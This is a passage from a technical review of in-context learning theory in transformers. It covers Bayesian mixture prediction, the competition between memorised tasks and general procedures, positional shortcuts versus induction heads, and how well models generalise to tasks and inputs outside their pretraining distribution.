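The best predictor for a mixture of task classes is always a single formula, which averages the predictions for each class, weighted by the probability of that class given the prompt. When one class has nearly all the probability, the output nearly matches that class's own predictor. A model could therefore appear to switch between algorithms without any switching step. Ma and colleagues use this formula directly in their proof, and Deora and colleagues use it to explain their results.

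Both accounts predict high accuracy on every class in the mixture, but ambiguous prompts can distinguish them. Suppose complex tasks have two weights and simple tasks have only the first, all weights are standard normal, and labels have no noise. The prompt contains one example, (1, 2), with the label 1. At the query (1, 0), the prediction is 1 if the task is simple and 0.2 if it is complex. The mixture formula gives a value in between, which depends on how common simple tasks were in pretraining.

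| Share of simple tasks in pretraining | Probability of the simple class | Prediction at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 0.31 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.68 |
| 90% | 93% | 0.94 |

A hard switch would output either 0.2 or 1. The clearest test would be to pretrain several models with different shares and see whether their predictions on ambiguous prompts change by the amounts in the formula. Another useful test would be to reorder the context examples. The Bayesian prediction doesn't depend on their order, but the output of a procedure that holds out fixed positions would change when examples move into or out of those positions.

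In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained a transformer on linear functions of 20 inputs. Half of the functions had all weights nonzero, and half had only two nonzero weights. Given 16 examples, the transformer did about as well on each class as a model trained on that class alone. On functions with about four nonzero weights, its predictions fell between those of the two specialised models.

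This resembles Bayesian averaging but differs from the exact result. The labels have no noise, and no rule with two nonzero weights can fit 16 labels that depend on four nonzero weights. The sparse class therefore has zero probability, and exact averaging uses only the dense class. A model that treats the labels as slightly noisy could still blend the two classes.

The conjunction experiments also conflict with exact averaging. After a teaching sequence, only one conjunction fits, so a predictor that averages over all conjunctions consistent with the prompt would make no further mistakes, even if it had never trained on such sequences. The transformer trained on random prompts still made mistakes after these sequences.

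The Bayesian formula therefore describes these models well on prompts like those in pretraining, and explains why Bai and colleagues' model performed well there even with short prompts. None of the experiments identifies a separate selection step inside a trained network. On unfamiliar prompts, exact Bayesian prediction can also fail to describe what the models do.

### Functions outside the mixture

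Yadlowsky and colleagues tested this limit with functions of one variable. They trained a model on a mixture of straight lines and sine waves, and it predicted well on both. They then gave it examples from a weighted sum of a line and a wave. The model's predictions were reasonable when one part dominated, but when both contributed substantially, they were erratic and did not follow the examples.

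A statistician could fit such a sum easily, but the pretraining tasks didn't require the model to learn how. The mixture formula doesn't help either, because neither class can produce the examples, so both have zero probability. In another test, the wave frequencies in pretraining averaged 1, and very low or high ones were extremely rare. The model performed well at common frequencies, but its performance fell sharply at the extremes.

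Markov chains of an unfamiliar order caused less trouble. Deora and colleagues' model, trained on orders 1 and 3, used order-3 statistics on order-4 sequences, so it ignored the oldest relevant symbol but kept the other three. On order-2 sequences, its predictions were about equally close to order-2 and order-3 statistics. Exact Bayesian averaging would converge to the order-3 rule for long prompts, since an order-2 chain is a special case of an order-3 chain. In both cases, the model had a procedure that roughly suited the new sequences, whereas neither a line nor a wave approximates an even blend of the two.

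## Stored tasks, shortcuts and general procedures competing in training

Most of the experiments so far used new tasks throughout pretraining. If pretraining instead reuses a fixed set of tasks, a model can also do well by learning those particular tasks.

Suppose each prompt lists balls drawn, with replacement, from an urn of red and blue balls, and the model has to predict the next colour. Pretraining uses only two urns, one 80% red and the other 20% red. After red, red, blue, the stored-task predictor gives the 80% urn a probability of 0.8, so it predicts red with probability 0.68. The general predictor treats every proportion of red as equally likely before the first draw, which is equivalent to adding one to each count, so it predicts red with probability (2 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 0.6.

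Both predictors follow Bayes' rule and differ only in which urns their priors include. On the two pretraining urns, the stored-task predictor has the lowest possible expected loss. On a new urn that is 60% red, its predictions can be badly wrong even after a long prompt. After 60 reds in 100 draws, it gives red a probability of almost exactly 0.8, while the general predictor gives 0.598.

The stored-task predictor has the lowest possible pretraining loss for any finite set of tasks, so a large enough network should learn it if trained for long enough. Yet trained models often learn the general predictor instead, or learn it first and lose it later. Several explanations have been proposed, and they differ on what determines which predictor a model learns. Below, $D$ is the number of distinct pretraining tasks and $N$ is the amount of pretraining, counted in steps or sequences.

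### A threshold in the number of tasks

Raventós and colleagues studied this in 2023 using linear regression in eight dimensions, with 16 examples per prompt and a noise variance of 0.25. They drew $D$ weight vectors once and reused them for 500,000 training steps of 256 prompts each, with fresh inputs and noise for each prompt. The general predictor for these tasks is ridge regression with a penalty of 0.25.

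When trained on up to about 64 tasks, the transformer closely matched the stored-task predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. The stored-task predictor also approaches ridge regression as the number of stored tasks grows, but the transformer did so with far fewer tasks. It therefore did much better than the stored-task predictor on new tasks and slightly worse on the training tasks.

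They then added training data without adding tasks, and found that the effect reversed somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More data brought the model closer to the stored-task predictor below that threshold and closer to ridge regression above it. A model trained on 32,768 tasks had already seen each one about 3,900 times, so it had plenty of opportunity to store them.

The threshold depends on both task difficulty and the network. It rose with task dimension, even at a constant signal-to-noise ratio. It also rose with more layers or wider embeddings and fell with stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights. In all these results, diversity means the number of distinct tasks, whereas *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* measures it by how widely the tasks are spread.

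### Accuracy against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the threshold as a trade-off. The stored-task predictor is more accurate on the pretraining tasks, but it is also more complex, because it has to contain all of them. They tested this idea in three settings:

- **Urns.** Each task is an urn with balls of 8, 12 or 16 colours. The stored-task predictor works out which of the $D$ urns the draws came from, and the general predictor adds one to each colour's count.
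- **Regression.** Each task is a weight vector, as in the experiments of Raventós and colleagues. The general predictor is again ridge regression.
- **Classification.** There are $D$ random items, each with a random label. A prompt shows noisy copies of some items with their labels, followed by another noisy copy of one of them without its label. The stored-task predictor recognises the item and recalls its label, ignoring the context. The general predictor looks for similar items in the context and uses their labels.

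They trained small transformers on 4 to 4,096 tasks, usually for 100,000 steps, and measured how close each model's predictions were to those of the stored-task predictor and the general predictor. Models trained on few tasks soon matched the stored-task predictor, while those trained on many stayed close to the general one. Models trained on an intermediate number of tasks first resembled the general predictor and later moved towards the stored-task one.

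To predict the timing, Wurgaft and colleagues treat pretraining as a Bayesian choice between the two predictors. Let $L_S$ and $L_G$ be the average losses of the stored-task and general predictors on pretraining sequences, and $C_S$ and $C_G$ their complexities in bits. The log odds in favour of the stored-task predictor are

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,(L_G - L_S)\;-\;\log 2\,\big(C_S^{\beta} - C_G^{\beta}\big).$$

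The model's prediction is then a weighted average of the two, with weight $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$ on the stored-task predictor.

The first term is the evidence from training. An ideal Bayesian learner would gain $L_G - L_S$ of evidence per sequence, so its total would grow in proportion to $N$. Neural networks learn less efficiently, and their loss typically falls as a power of $N$. Adding up these diminishing improvements gives $N^{1-\alpha}$ instead of $N$, multiplied by a constant $\gamma$.

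The second term is a preference for simplicity that exists before training. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that a predictor of complexity $C$ has a prior probability proportional to $2^{-C^\beta}$. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program for a predictor, so they compressed each predictor's code and data with four standard compression programs and used the smallest size. For the stored-task predictor, the data include the full list of tasks.

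They fitted $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ on 80% of the combinations of $N$ and $D$ and kept the rest for testing. With only three fitted constants, the formula still matched the transformers' predictions very well, with an average $R^2$ of 0.97 for regression, an agreement of 0.92 for classification and a rank correlation of 0.97 for urns. But the held-out combinations lay within the same grid as the fitted ones, and all the prompts came from pretraining tasks, so these results don't establish that the formula works in new settings or on new tasks.

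### When the switch happens

The switch comes when $\eta = 0$, which gives

$$N^* = \left[\frac{\log 2\,\big(C_S^{\beta} - C_G^{\beta}\big)}{\gamma\,(L_G - L_S)}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

This example uses invented numbers, with $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.3$ and $\gamma = 0.2$. The general predictor takes 4,000 bits, and the stored-task predictor takes 4,000 bits plus 128 bits per task (eight numbers at 16 bits each). The stored-task predictor's accuracy advantage, $L_G - L_S$, shrinks as the number of tasks grows, so the example uses 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10 for 64, 256 and 1,024 tasks. The middle columns give the weight on the stored-task predictor.

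| Tasks | After 10,000 steps | After 100,000 steps | After 1,000,000 steps | Switch at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 67% | 100% | 100% | 6,900 steps |
| 256 | 0.7% | 83% | 100% | 69,000 steps |
| 1,024 | 0% | 0% | 99% | 610,000 steps |

Quadrupling the number of tasks makes the switch happen about nine or ten times later in training. If training stopped at 100,000 steps for all three models, there would seem to be a threshold between 256 and 1,024 tasks, even though every model would eventually switch if trained for longer.

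Raising the dimension of the tasks affects both the complexity term and the accuracy advantage in the formula. If the dimension doubles to 16, each stored task takes 256 bits instead of 128, and the complexity term for 256 tasks rises by 43%. If the accuracy advantage stayed the same, the switch would move from 69,000 to about 142,000 steps. But general procedures also tend to need more examples in higher dimensions, which increases the advantage of having stored the tasks. If that advantage also rose by 43%, the switch would not move. The formula therefore doesn't determine whether a higher dimension generally makes the switch earlier or later. In the regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues, the threshold rose with dimension, which suggests that the extra complexity mattered more there.

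The complexity measure failed for classification with 16-dimensional items. With few items, the two predictors had almost the same loss and compressed size, so the formula did not clearly favor either, but the trained transformers closely matched the stored-task predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues got a good fit by multiplying the general predictor's size by five in these cases, though the formula still gave the stored-task predictor too little weight for some small sets.

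A likely reason is that a short program can be hard for a transformer to learn. Comparing a query with every item in the context takes a few lines of code, but a transformer has to adjust its attention to do it. It can memorise a handful of labels more directly. The correction is reasonable, but Wurgaft and colleagues chose it after seeing the result. Compressed size is therefore an unreliable guide to how easily a transformer can learn something.

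In wider networks, the fitted $\beta$ was smaller, so complexity counted for less and the models stored more tasks. Raventós and colleagues similarly found higher thresholds in larger models.

### Does more training ever favour the general predictor?

Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the claim that, above the threshold, more training only brings a model closer to the general predictor. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the models got closer to both the general predictor, ridge regression, and the stored-task predictor during training. They approached the stored-task predictor faster, so their relative position shifted towards it.

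This is a good reason not to judge a model by its distance from one predictor alone. It doesn't directly refute Raventós and colleagues, however, because their threshold was above 16,000 tasks, and Wurgaft and colleagues used at most 4,096. The formula from Wurgaft and colleagues implies that the switch always happens eventually if the stored-task predictor has a lower loss. With enough tasks, though, the losses become almost equal, and the switch could take longer than anyone would train.

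The longest urn runs lasted 2 million steps with 256 urns and 10 million with 512. In both, the model switched late in training, but not when the formula predicted. With a constant learning rate, some models also stopped changing before they fully matched the stored-task predictor. Gradually lowering the learning rate could fix this, but the result depended on small details. In one regression experiment, it worked with 500 warm-up steps and failed with 5,000.

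### A race inside the network

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, explain the threshold by how quickly the model learns each solution. They used a classification task like the one above, but with exact copies instead of noisy ones. Each prompt had 100 labeled items in 63 dimensions, and the query was always one of them. Their one-layer transformer memorized the labels when the pretraining set had far fewer than about 10,000 items. With far more, it learned to find the query's copy in the context and use its label.

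When trained separately, the memorising part of the network could learn up to 50,000 items, well above the threshold. A lack of capacity therefore does not explain the threshold in this network, although it could in others.

Their simplified model adds the outputs of two separate parts. One part memorises the label of each item. The other uses attention and has only two adjustable numbers: $s$, which controls how sharply it focuses on items that match the query, and $w$, which controls how much the label it finds counts. Early in training, for a context of $n$ items,

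$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{c}{n}\big(e^{s} - c' w\big), \qquad \frac{ds}{dt} = \frac{c}{n}\, w\, e^{s}.$$

Here $c$ is the average probability that the memorising part gives to the wrong label, and $c'$ is a number between 0 and 1. $c$ starts at about ½ and falls as the network memorises more labels. The attention part then learns more slowly because less error is left to correct. If memorisation finishes first, the attention part never learns the general procedure.

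If memorisation made no progress, the attention part would take about $\sqrt{2\pi}\,n\,e^{-s_0}$ units of time, where $s_0$ is the starting value of $s$ and time is proportional to training steps. For $n = 100$ and $s_0 = 0$, this is about 250 units. The general procedure wins if the attention part's time is less than $2\int_0^\infty c\,dt$, which measures how long memorisation takes.

Suppose $c$ falls exponentially with a time constant of 200 units. The integral then reaches only 200, and the model never learns the general procedure. The model learns it after about 540 units if the time constant is 300, and after about 290 if it is 1,000. A small difference in the time constant near the threshold can therefore determine whether the model learns the procedure.

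The starting value $s_0$ is random, so runs on the same data can end differently. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 models with item counts near the threshold. Some learned the general procedure fairly early and others never did, with few cases in between.

They also measured how memorisation time grows with the number of items, $D$, and found it to be roughly proportional to $D^{0.7}$. The time to learn the general procedure is proportional to the context length, $n$, so the threshold should grow as $n^{1/0.7}$, or about $n^{1.43}$. The measured exponent in the original transformer was 1.41, so doubling the context length raises the threshold by a factor of about 2.7. A longer context makes the general procedure slower to learn but does not change the memorising part's task.

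One further experiment is hard to explain by a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. In ordinary prompts, the numbers of positive and negative labels differ slightly by chance, and the more common label is slightly more likely to be correct. This pushes $w$ in the right direction early in training. When Nguyen and Reddy gave every context exactly 50 labels of each kind, the threshold rose greatly and many more runs failed to learn the general procedure. Balancing the labels removes the early push but barely changes either predictor's accuracy or code length.

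### How much data the stored tasks need

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026) return to the urns in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* and calculate how much data each predictor requires. They describe the urns as topics and the balls as words. There are $D$ topics, each a random probability distribution over a vocabulary of $K$ words. Each of the $N$ training documents contains $T$ words drawn from one topic. The model has to predict the next word.

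Even the best possible learner doesn't know the topics exactly, so its loss is higher than that of the stored-task predictor, which does. For large $N$, the average excess loss per word is

$$\frac{D(K-1)}{2NT} \approx \frac{DK}{2NT}.$$

The numerator counts the unknown numbers in all the topics. Each topic has $K-1$ of them because its probabilities must add up to one. The product $NT$ is the total number of training words.

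We can derive this by assuming that the learner can tell which documents share a topic, which is easy if they are long. A topic then has about $N/D$ documents, or $m = NT/D$ words. If a word has probability $p$, its observed frequency has a variance of $p(1-p)/m$. For small errors, the extra loss is half the sum, over all words, of the squared error divided by $p$. On average this equals

$$\frac12\sum_{\text{words}} \frac{1-p}{m} = \frac{K-1}{2m} = \frac{D(K-1)}{2NT}.$$

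The full proof reaches the same result without assuming that the learner can sort the documents. The information $N$ documents give about the topics grows as $\frac12 D(K-1)\log N$, so one more document adds about $D(K-1)/(2N)$. Dividing this by the document's $T$ words gives the result. The proof does require documents long enough to determine the topics in principle.

The general predictor needs to learn much less. It gives a word that has appeared $k$ times among the first $t$ words a probability of $(k+1)/(t+K)$, which is a linear function of the word counts apart from the scaling. Estimating such a function from data requires learning $K^2$ numbers, which adds about $K^2/(2NT)$ to the loss, whatever the number of topics. The general predictor becomes useful once this added loss is smaller than $G$, its average improvement over giving every word equal probability. That happens at about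 $K^2/(2TG)$ documents, while the stored topics become learnable at about $DK/T$.

For $K = 32$ words and documents of length $T = 128$, the exact formula for the general predictor's loss gives $G \approx 0.23$. (The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct word.)

| Topics | General predictor, from about | Stored topics, from about |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 17 documents | 8 documents |
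| 512 | 17 documents | 128 documents |
| 8,192 | 17 documents | 2,048 documents |

With 512 or more topics, a learner has a clear interval in which it can use the general predictor but can't yet have learned the topics. It has no such interval with 32 topics. At ten times the numbers in the last column, the best learner's excess loss is about 0.05.

Cagnetta and Christensen trained one-layer transformers on many combinations of $K$, $D$ and $T$. The curves for loss on familiar topics nearly coincided when plotted against $NT/(DK)$, and the excess loss fell in inverse proportion to this ratio, as the theory predicts. The loss on new topics first fell at a scale that didn't depend on $D$, then rose steeply near $N = DK/T$. They fitted no constants to get this agreement.

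The agreement is strong evidence about the scales on which the two predictors appear. The theory is less complete for the general predictor, because the $K^2$ estimate assumes that the learner fits a linear function of the counts, which has not been proven for transformers. The experiments also used training settings found through a wide search, so a carelessly trained transformer may need more data.

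They object to calling the stored-task predictor "memorising", because it learns topics rather than individual documents. It predicts new documents very well when their topics appeared in training. But when trained on only 32 topics with a 64-word vocabulary, their transformer did worse on new topics than giving every word the same probability would have.

### Where the accounts disagree

All three explanations allow the general predictor to appear first and the stored-task predictor to take over later, but they differ on the cause and on what would change the outcome.

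The accounts disagree most clearly about what makes the general predictor difficult to learn. Its code is short for any vocabulary, so it looks equally simple for 32 and 1,000 words when measured by compressed size. In the topic theory, the number of parameters to learn grows as $K^2$, and the model learns the general predictor first only if $D$ is well above $K/(2G)$. Larger vocabularies should therefore favour stored tasks when there are few topics. This may also explain Wurgaft and colleagues' failed case, because comparing 16-dimensional items requires more learned weights than comparing eight-dimensional ones, while the code stays the same length. The amount the network must learn seems a better measure of difficulty than the length of the code.

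The accounts also give different growth rates. The topic theory implies that the data needed to store the tasks grow in proportion to $D$, whereas in Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments the time of the switch grew faster than that. Both concern urns, but the results needn't conflict, because the theory concerns how many different documents a well-trained model needs, while the experiments measured how many steps a particular training run takes. Repeating a small set of documents many times would separate the effect of more documents from that of more steps. The topic theory implies that no amount of repetition can reveal the topics if $NT$ is far below $DK$.

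Near the threshold, the weighted average in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula allows any mixture of the two predictors, but Nguyen and Reddy predict that each run ends up with one or the other, depending on its random starting weights. Their experiment with 250 runs supports this for exact copying. The average of such runs could look like a mixture even if no single model mixes the two, so tests of the formula near the threshold should report each run separately.

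The loss of a general procedure during long training is usually called transience, a term from Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023). Cagnetta and Christensen consider it inevitable as the training set grows, unless something limits the model or its training. In Nguyen and Reddy's model, it happens only when the attention part's weights are penalised. These results probably differ because the tasks differ. In exact copying, the memorised label and the copied label are both correct during training, so the parts of the model that produce them can coexist. With urns, the two predictors give different probabilities for the same prompt, and a model can't match both.

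Describing the competition sometimes takes more than two predictors. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) found four for mixtures of Markov chains. There are four because a model can either retrieve stored chains or infer a new one, and can do either from counts of single symbols or of adjacent pairs.

### Shortcuts based on position

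More data helps a model store tasks, but it doesn't necessarily help remove a shortcut. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies a copying task in which two rules fit every training sequence perfectly. Each sequence has $\ell$ irrelevant symbols, a trigger symbol, an output symbol, another $\ell$ irrelevant symbols, and the same trigger again. The model has to predict the output symbol that followed the first trigger.

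One solution is an induction head, a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and copies what came after it. The other is a positional shortcut. For $\ell = 3$, the second trigger is always at position 9 and the answer at position 5, so the model can copy position 5. If a test sequence has one irrelevant symbol before the first trigger and five after the output, the second trigger is still at position 9, but the answer is at position 3. The induction head still copies the answer, but the shortcut copies an irrelevant symbol.

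Kawata and colleagues proved that the outcome depends on how varied the distances are. If $q_\ell$ is the probability of distance $\ell$ in pretraining, the max-sum ratio is

$$R = \frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}.$$

The ratio compares the strength of the two solutions after one large gradient step. Every distance strengthens the same induction rule, so that rule gets the sum of their contributions. Each distance also strengthens its own link between two positions, so the best positional link gets only the largest single contribution. The contributions shrink with $\ell$ because attention starts out spread evenly over the sequence, so each symbol in a longer sequence gets less of it.

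If every sequence has $\ell = 3$, then $R = 1$. If $\ell$ is equally likely to be any whole number from 3 to 8, the equal probabilities cancel and

$$R = \frac{1/3}{1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8} \approx 0.27.$$

The range from 10 to 15 also contains six distances but gives a ratio of about 0.20, because its contributions are more equal.

The threshold for $R$ is inversely proportional to the number of possible triggers. With more triggers, each gets a smaller share of the training signal for the induction rule, while the positional links stay just as strong. Adding triggers therefore makes the general rule harder to learn, whereas adding tasks has the opposite effect in the urn and regression experiments. More variety helps a model learn the general procedure only if it weakens the alternative to that procedure.

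The theorem holds even with unlimited training sequences, so the shortcut isn't a result of too little data. The trained model solves sequences with any arrangement of distances that fits the maximum length if $R$ is below one value, but fails on some of them if $R$ is above another. The exact constants are unknown, so the theorem doesn't determine whether 0.27 is low enough for a given number of triggers.

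In an experiment with two triggers, training only on distance $\ell = 3$ produced a strong link from position 9 to position 5 and only a weak induction rule. Training on distances from 3 to 8 produced a stronger induction rule. The proof assumes a simplified one-layer model whose input already includes the previous symbol at each position, and one gradient step for each of its two weight matrices. A three-layer transformer with ordinary training showed the same trend, but the change from shortcut to induction head was more gradual.

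The theory also shows how to get enough variety with the least compute. Longer sequences take more compute to process, and the most efficient mixture that meets the condition makes the probability of each distance proportional to the distance. With four triggers, and the condition taken as $R \le \frac14$, this mixture uses distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Every contribution $q_\ell/\ell$ is then equal, and $R$ is exactly ¼.

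### Modular arithmetic and depth

The general procedure in the tasks above is fairly simple, often just counting or copying. He, Doshi and colleagues (2024) studied a harder procedure in *Learning to Grok*. Each of their tasks has two hidden whole numbers, $a$ and $b$, and the label of an input $(x, y)$ is the remainder of $ax + by$ after division by a prime $p$. They pretrained on some pairs $(a, b)$ and held out the others for testing.

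Suppose $p = 7$, and the prompt gives $(1, 0)$ the label 2 and $(0, 1)$ the label 3. Then $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, and the label of $(4, 5)$ is the remainder when $4 \cdot 2 + 5 \cdot 3 = 23$ is divided by 7, which is 2. The prompt contains enough information to find the label, so the difficulty lies in the calculation, as it does with parity (the case $p = 2$).

The models again went from solving only the pretraining tasks to solving new ones as the number of pretraining tasks increased. A transformer needed at least two blocks, each with an attention layer and a feedforward layer, to solve new tasks. Deeper models could also solve them, but lost this ability if training continued for too long, so the researchers had to stop training early. The deeper models also switched methods within a prompt, using one with few context examples and another with many.

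## Predicting behaviour outside the training distribution

Knowing a model's procedure is most useful for prompts that nobody has tested. The argument for relying on it there makes three claims:

1. The pretraining tasks determine which procedure a model learns.
2. We can work out what that procedure does on prompts unlike those in pretraining.
3. The model still follows the procedure on those prompts.

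If all three are true, we can predict the model's answers off-distribution, even when those answers are wrong. For example, if we know that a model averages, we can predict which queries it will mislabel.

The argument works well for Frei and Vardi's linear layer because pretraining on strong signals makes the layer approximately average the examples in the prompt, averaging also works on weak signals, and the layer applies the same formula to every prompt. A softmax transformer isn't guaranteed to apply one formula to every prompt, and the evidence on how it behaves depends on whether the new prompts differ from the training prompts in their inputs, noise, length or tasks.

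### New inputs, noise levels and prompt lengths

A linear attention layer's failures can be predicted when its procedure is known. Suppose it was pretrained on regression tasks with long prompts and inputs of variance 1 in every direction, so that $W$ is close to the identity matrix. In a long test prompt, the average of $y_i x_i$ tends to $\Lambda w$, where $w$ is the task's weight vector and $\Lambda$ is the covariance of the inputs in that prompt. If only the task changes, $\Lambda$ is still the identity, and the layer recovers the new $w$ whatever its direction or length. If every input doubles, $\Lambda$ becomes $4I$, and every prediction is four times too large.

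Zhang and colleagues showed more generally that the trained layer still works on new tasks and new query distributions, but not when the covariance of the context inputs changes. In the experiments in *In-Context Learning of Linear Systems* (2024), a linear transformer with diverse pretraining also did well on new tasks and failed when the covariance of the inputs changed. Large softmax transformers did better on new inputs in Zhang and colleagues' tests, especially if the covariance had varied between pretraining prompts, so the linear formula underestimates their performance on such inputs.

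The prediction is more accurate when the noise changes. Garg and colleagues' model, trained on clean labels, still tracked least squares when the labels in its prompts were noisy. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, repeated the test with a transformer that reads the whole prompt at once instead of from left to right. It also tracked least squares, except when the number of examples was close to the dimension.

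We can therefore calculate where the noise will do harm. The table gives the expected squared error, excluding the noise in the query's own label, for 20 dimensions with weights and noise of variance 1. The ridge values are large-dimension approximations.

| Context examples | Least squares | Ridge with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | infinite | 4.0 |
| 25 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| 40 | 1.05 | 0.91 |
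| 100 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A model that learned least squares from clean tasks should do badly on noisy prompts of about 20 to 25 examples and almost as well as possible on long ones.

Models can also predict poorly at prompt lengths they weren't trained on. One reason is positional encodings, the vectors that many transformers add to each part of the prompt to mark its place. A model never learns to use the encodings for positions beyond its pretraining length. In *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), models trained on prompts of at most 44 examples did worst on longer prompts when they had positional encodings, and removing the encodings helped. Models trained only on prompts of more than 45 examples got worse on prompts of fewer than about 20, even without positional encodings. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian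 Prism* (2023) reports that removing the encodings greatly improved predictions on longer linear regression prompts and hardly affected predictions on prompts of familiar length.

Least squares works on prompts of any length, and its result doesn't depend on the order of the examples. A model that matches it closely on familiar prompts can therefore stop matching it on longer ones because of a design choice unrelated to the tasks.

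A linear layer has no positional encodings, but the shrinkage caused by short pretraining prompts remains at any test prompt length. With ten dimensions and 20 clean examples per pretraining prompt, the formula for $\Gamma$ gives $W = I/1.55$. Predictions on very long prompts are therefore 35% too small, which leaves an error equal to 13% of the labels' variance.

### An exact formula for new tasks

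Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, calculated how linear attention performs when only the tasks change between pretraining and testing. Pretraining has $B$ prompts of $N$ examples each, and every prompt uses one of $D$ distinct tasks. The task weight vectors come from a normal distribution with covariance $C_{\text{train}}$ in pretraining and $C_{\text{test}}$ in testing. The inputs have variance $1/d$ in each direction, and the label noise has variance $\rho$.

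The case of unlimited prompts and tasks is simple enough to derive directly. After rescaling, the average in a prompt equals the true weight vector plus noise. If $c$ is the average task variance per direction, that noise has variance

$$\nu = \frac{d\,(\rho + c)}{N}$$

in each direction. Let $c_i$ be the variance of the pretraining tasks in direction $i$. The best $W$ multiplies the estimate in that direction by $c_i/(c_i+\nu)$, so it trusts directions in which pretraining tasks varied a lot and shrinks the others. If the test tasks have variances $s_i$ with the same average $c$, the error on top of the label noise is

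$$\frac1d\sum_i \left[\, s_i\Big(\frac{\nu}{c_i+\nu}\Big)^2 + \nu\Big(\frac{c_i}{c_i+\nu}\Big)^2 \right].$$

The first term is the part of the test task that the layer shrinks away. The second is noise that it lets through.

For example, suppose half of the directions have a pretraining variance of 1.9 and the other half 0.1, with $N = 2d$ and $\rho = 0.01$. The errors below are given as fractions of the noiseless labels' variance.

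| Test tasks | Error |
|---|---|
| Only in the strong directions | 21% |
| Same mixture as in pretraining | 24% |
| Equal variance in all directions | 53% |
| Only in the weak directions | 86% |

A layer pretrained on tasks with equal variance in all directions would have a 34% error on every row. The uneven layer does best on tasks concentrated in its strong directions, where it is more accurate than on its pretraining distribution. Letey and colleagues prove that, for a fixed total variance and $B > d^2$, the easiest test tasks all lie along the strongest pretraining direction.

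Their full formula covers finite $B$ and $D$, in the limit where the dimension is large and $N/d$, $D/d$ and $B/d^2$ stay fixed. The error is a term that ignores the directions of the test tasks, plus

$$\frac1d \operatorname{tr}(C_{\text{test}}K), \qquad K = qF + (q\tilde\lambda - \nu^2)F'.$$

Here $R$ is the covariance of the $D$ tasks actually used, $F$ is the large-dimension equivalent of $(R+\nu I)^{-1}$, and $F'$ is the derivative of $F$ with respect to $\nu$. The number $q$ reflects the error left by a finite set of pretraining prompts. The number $\tilde\lambda$ is zero when $B > d^2$, and otherwise adds to $\nu$. With unlimited prompts and tasks, $K$ becomes $\nu^2(C_{\text{train}}+\nu I)^{-2}$, which gives the first term of the sum above.

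Letey and colleagues call the trace term the misalignment error. It is large when the test tasks vary most in directions where the pretraining tasks varied least. In simulations with 120 dimensions, the measured errors agreed with the formula.

### When more tasks make things worse

More distinct pretraining tasks may not always help. Suppose half of the directions never occur in the pretraining tasks, and all test tasks lie in those directions. The layer can't recover anything useful about such a test task. If it was pretrained on only a handful of tasks, it also ignores most other directions, so it predicts roughly zero and has an error of about 100%.

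With more tasks, the layer learns to use all the familiar directions. The test task has no component in those directions, but the noise in the average does, and the layer now passes that noise on. With unlimited prompts and the same $N$ and $\rho$ as before, the error rises to about 104% for $D = d/10$ and 116% for unlimited tasks. Letey and colleagues' simulations also showed that the error on badly aligned test tasks could rise with the number of distinct tasks, while the error on well-aligned ones fell.

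Pretraining on a distribution that differs from the test distribution can sometimes give better results than matching the two. Letey and colleagues studied tasks whose variance along each direction falls off as a power of that direction's rank. When there were few distinct tasks, pretraining with a steeper fall-off than in the test tasks lowered the test error, because the layer learned a few important directions well instead of many badly. The benefit shrank as the number of tasks grew, and too steep a fall-off hurt performance.

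The formula is exact only for the linear layer, but it was also tested against a two-layer transformer with softmax attention, trained in 20 dimensions and evaluated on many task distributions. The misalignment error ranked these distributions in nearly the same order as the transformer's actual error, with a rank correlation of 0.99. A simplified measure that uses only $F$ reached 0.98, and $\operatorname{tr}(C_{\text{test}}C_{\text{train}}^{-1})$, which ignores the limited amount of data, reached 0.96. A standard measure of similarity between matrices reached only 0.39.

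So alignment matters for softmax models too, but the test hardly distinguishes the exact formula from cruder versions of it. A rank correlation also shows only that the formula puts the errors in the right order, so the transformer's errors could be several times larger or smaller than the formula predicts.

### Between and beyond the pretraining tasks

In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied in-context learning on tasks that had zero probability in pretraining. They drew half of the pretraining weight vectors from each of two perpendicular subspaces. A test task can combine the two subspaces, for example with a weight vector at 45 degrees to both.

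For the best linear layer, with long prompts and tasks that lie exactly in the subspaces, these in-between tasks cause no additional error. The layer's matrix $W$ becomes a projection onto everything the two subspaces span together, so it keeps any combination of them intact. If the test tasks instead tilt out of the span by an angle $\theta$, the additional error is

$$q\sin^2\theta,$$

where $q$ is here the dimension of the span. The weight vectors have an average squared length of $q$, and the projection removes a share $\sin^2\theta$ of it. At 30 degrees the layer loses a quarter of the labels' variance, and at 90 degrees all of it.

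A six-layer GPT-2-type transformer behaved the same way in 20 dimensions with a ten-dimensional span. With long enough prompts, its error was nearly zero between the subspaces and approached the theoretical value outside them. Its failure outside the subspaces agrees with what Hill and colleagues found when they restricted the weight vectors to a subspace.

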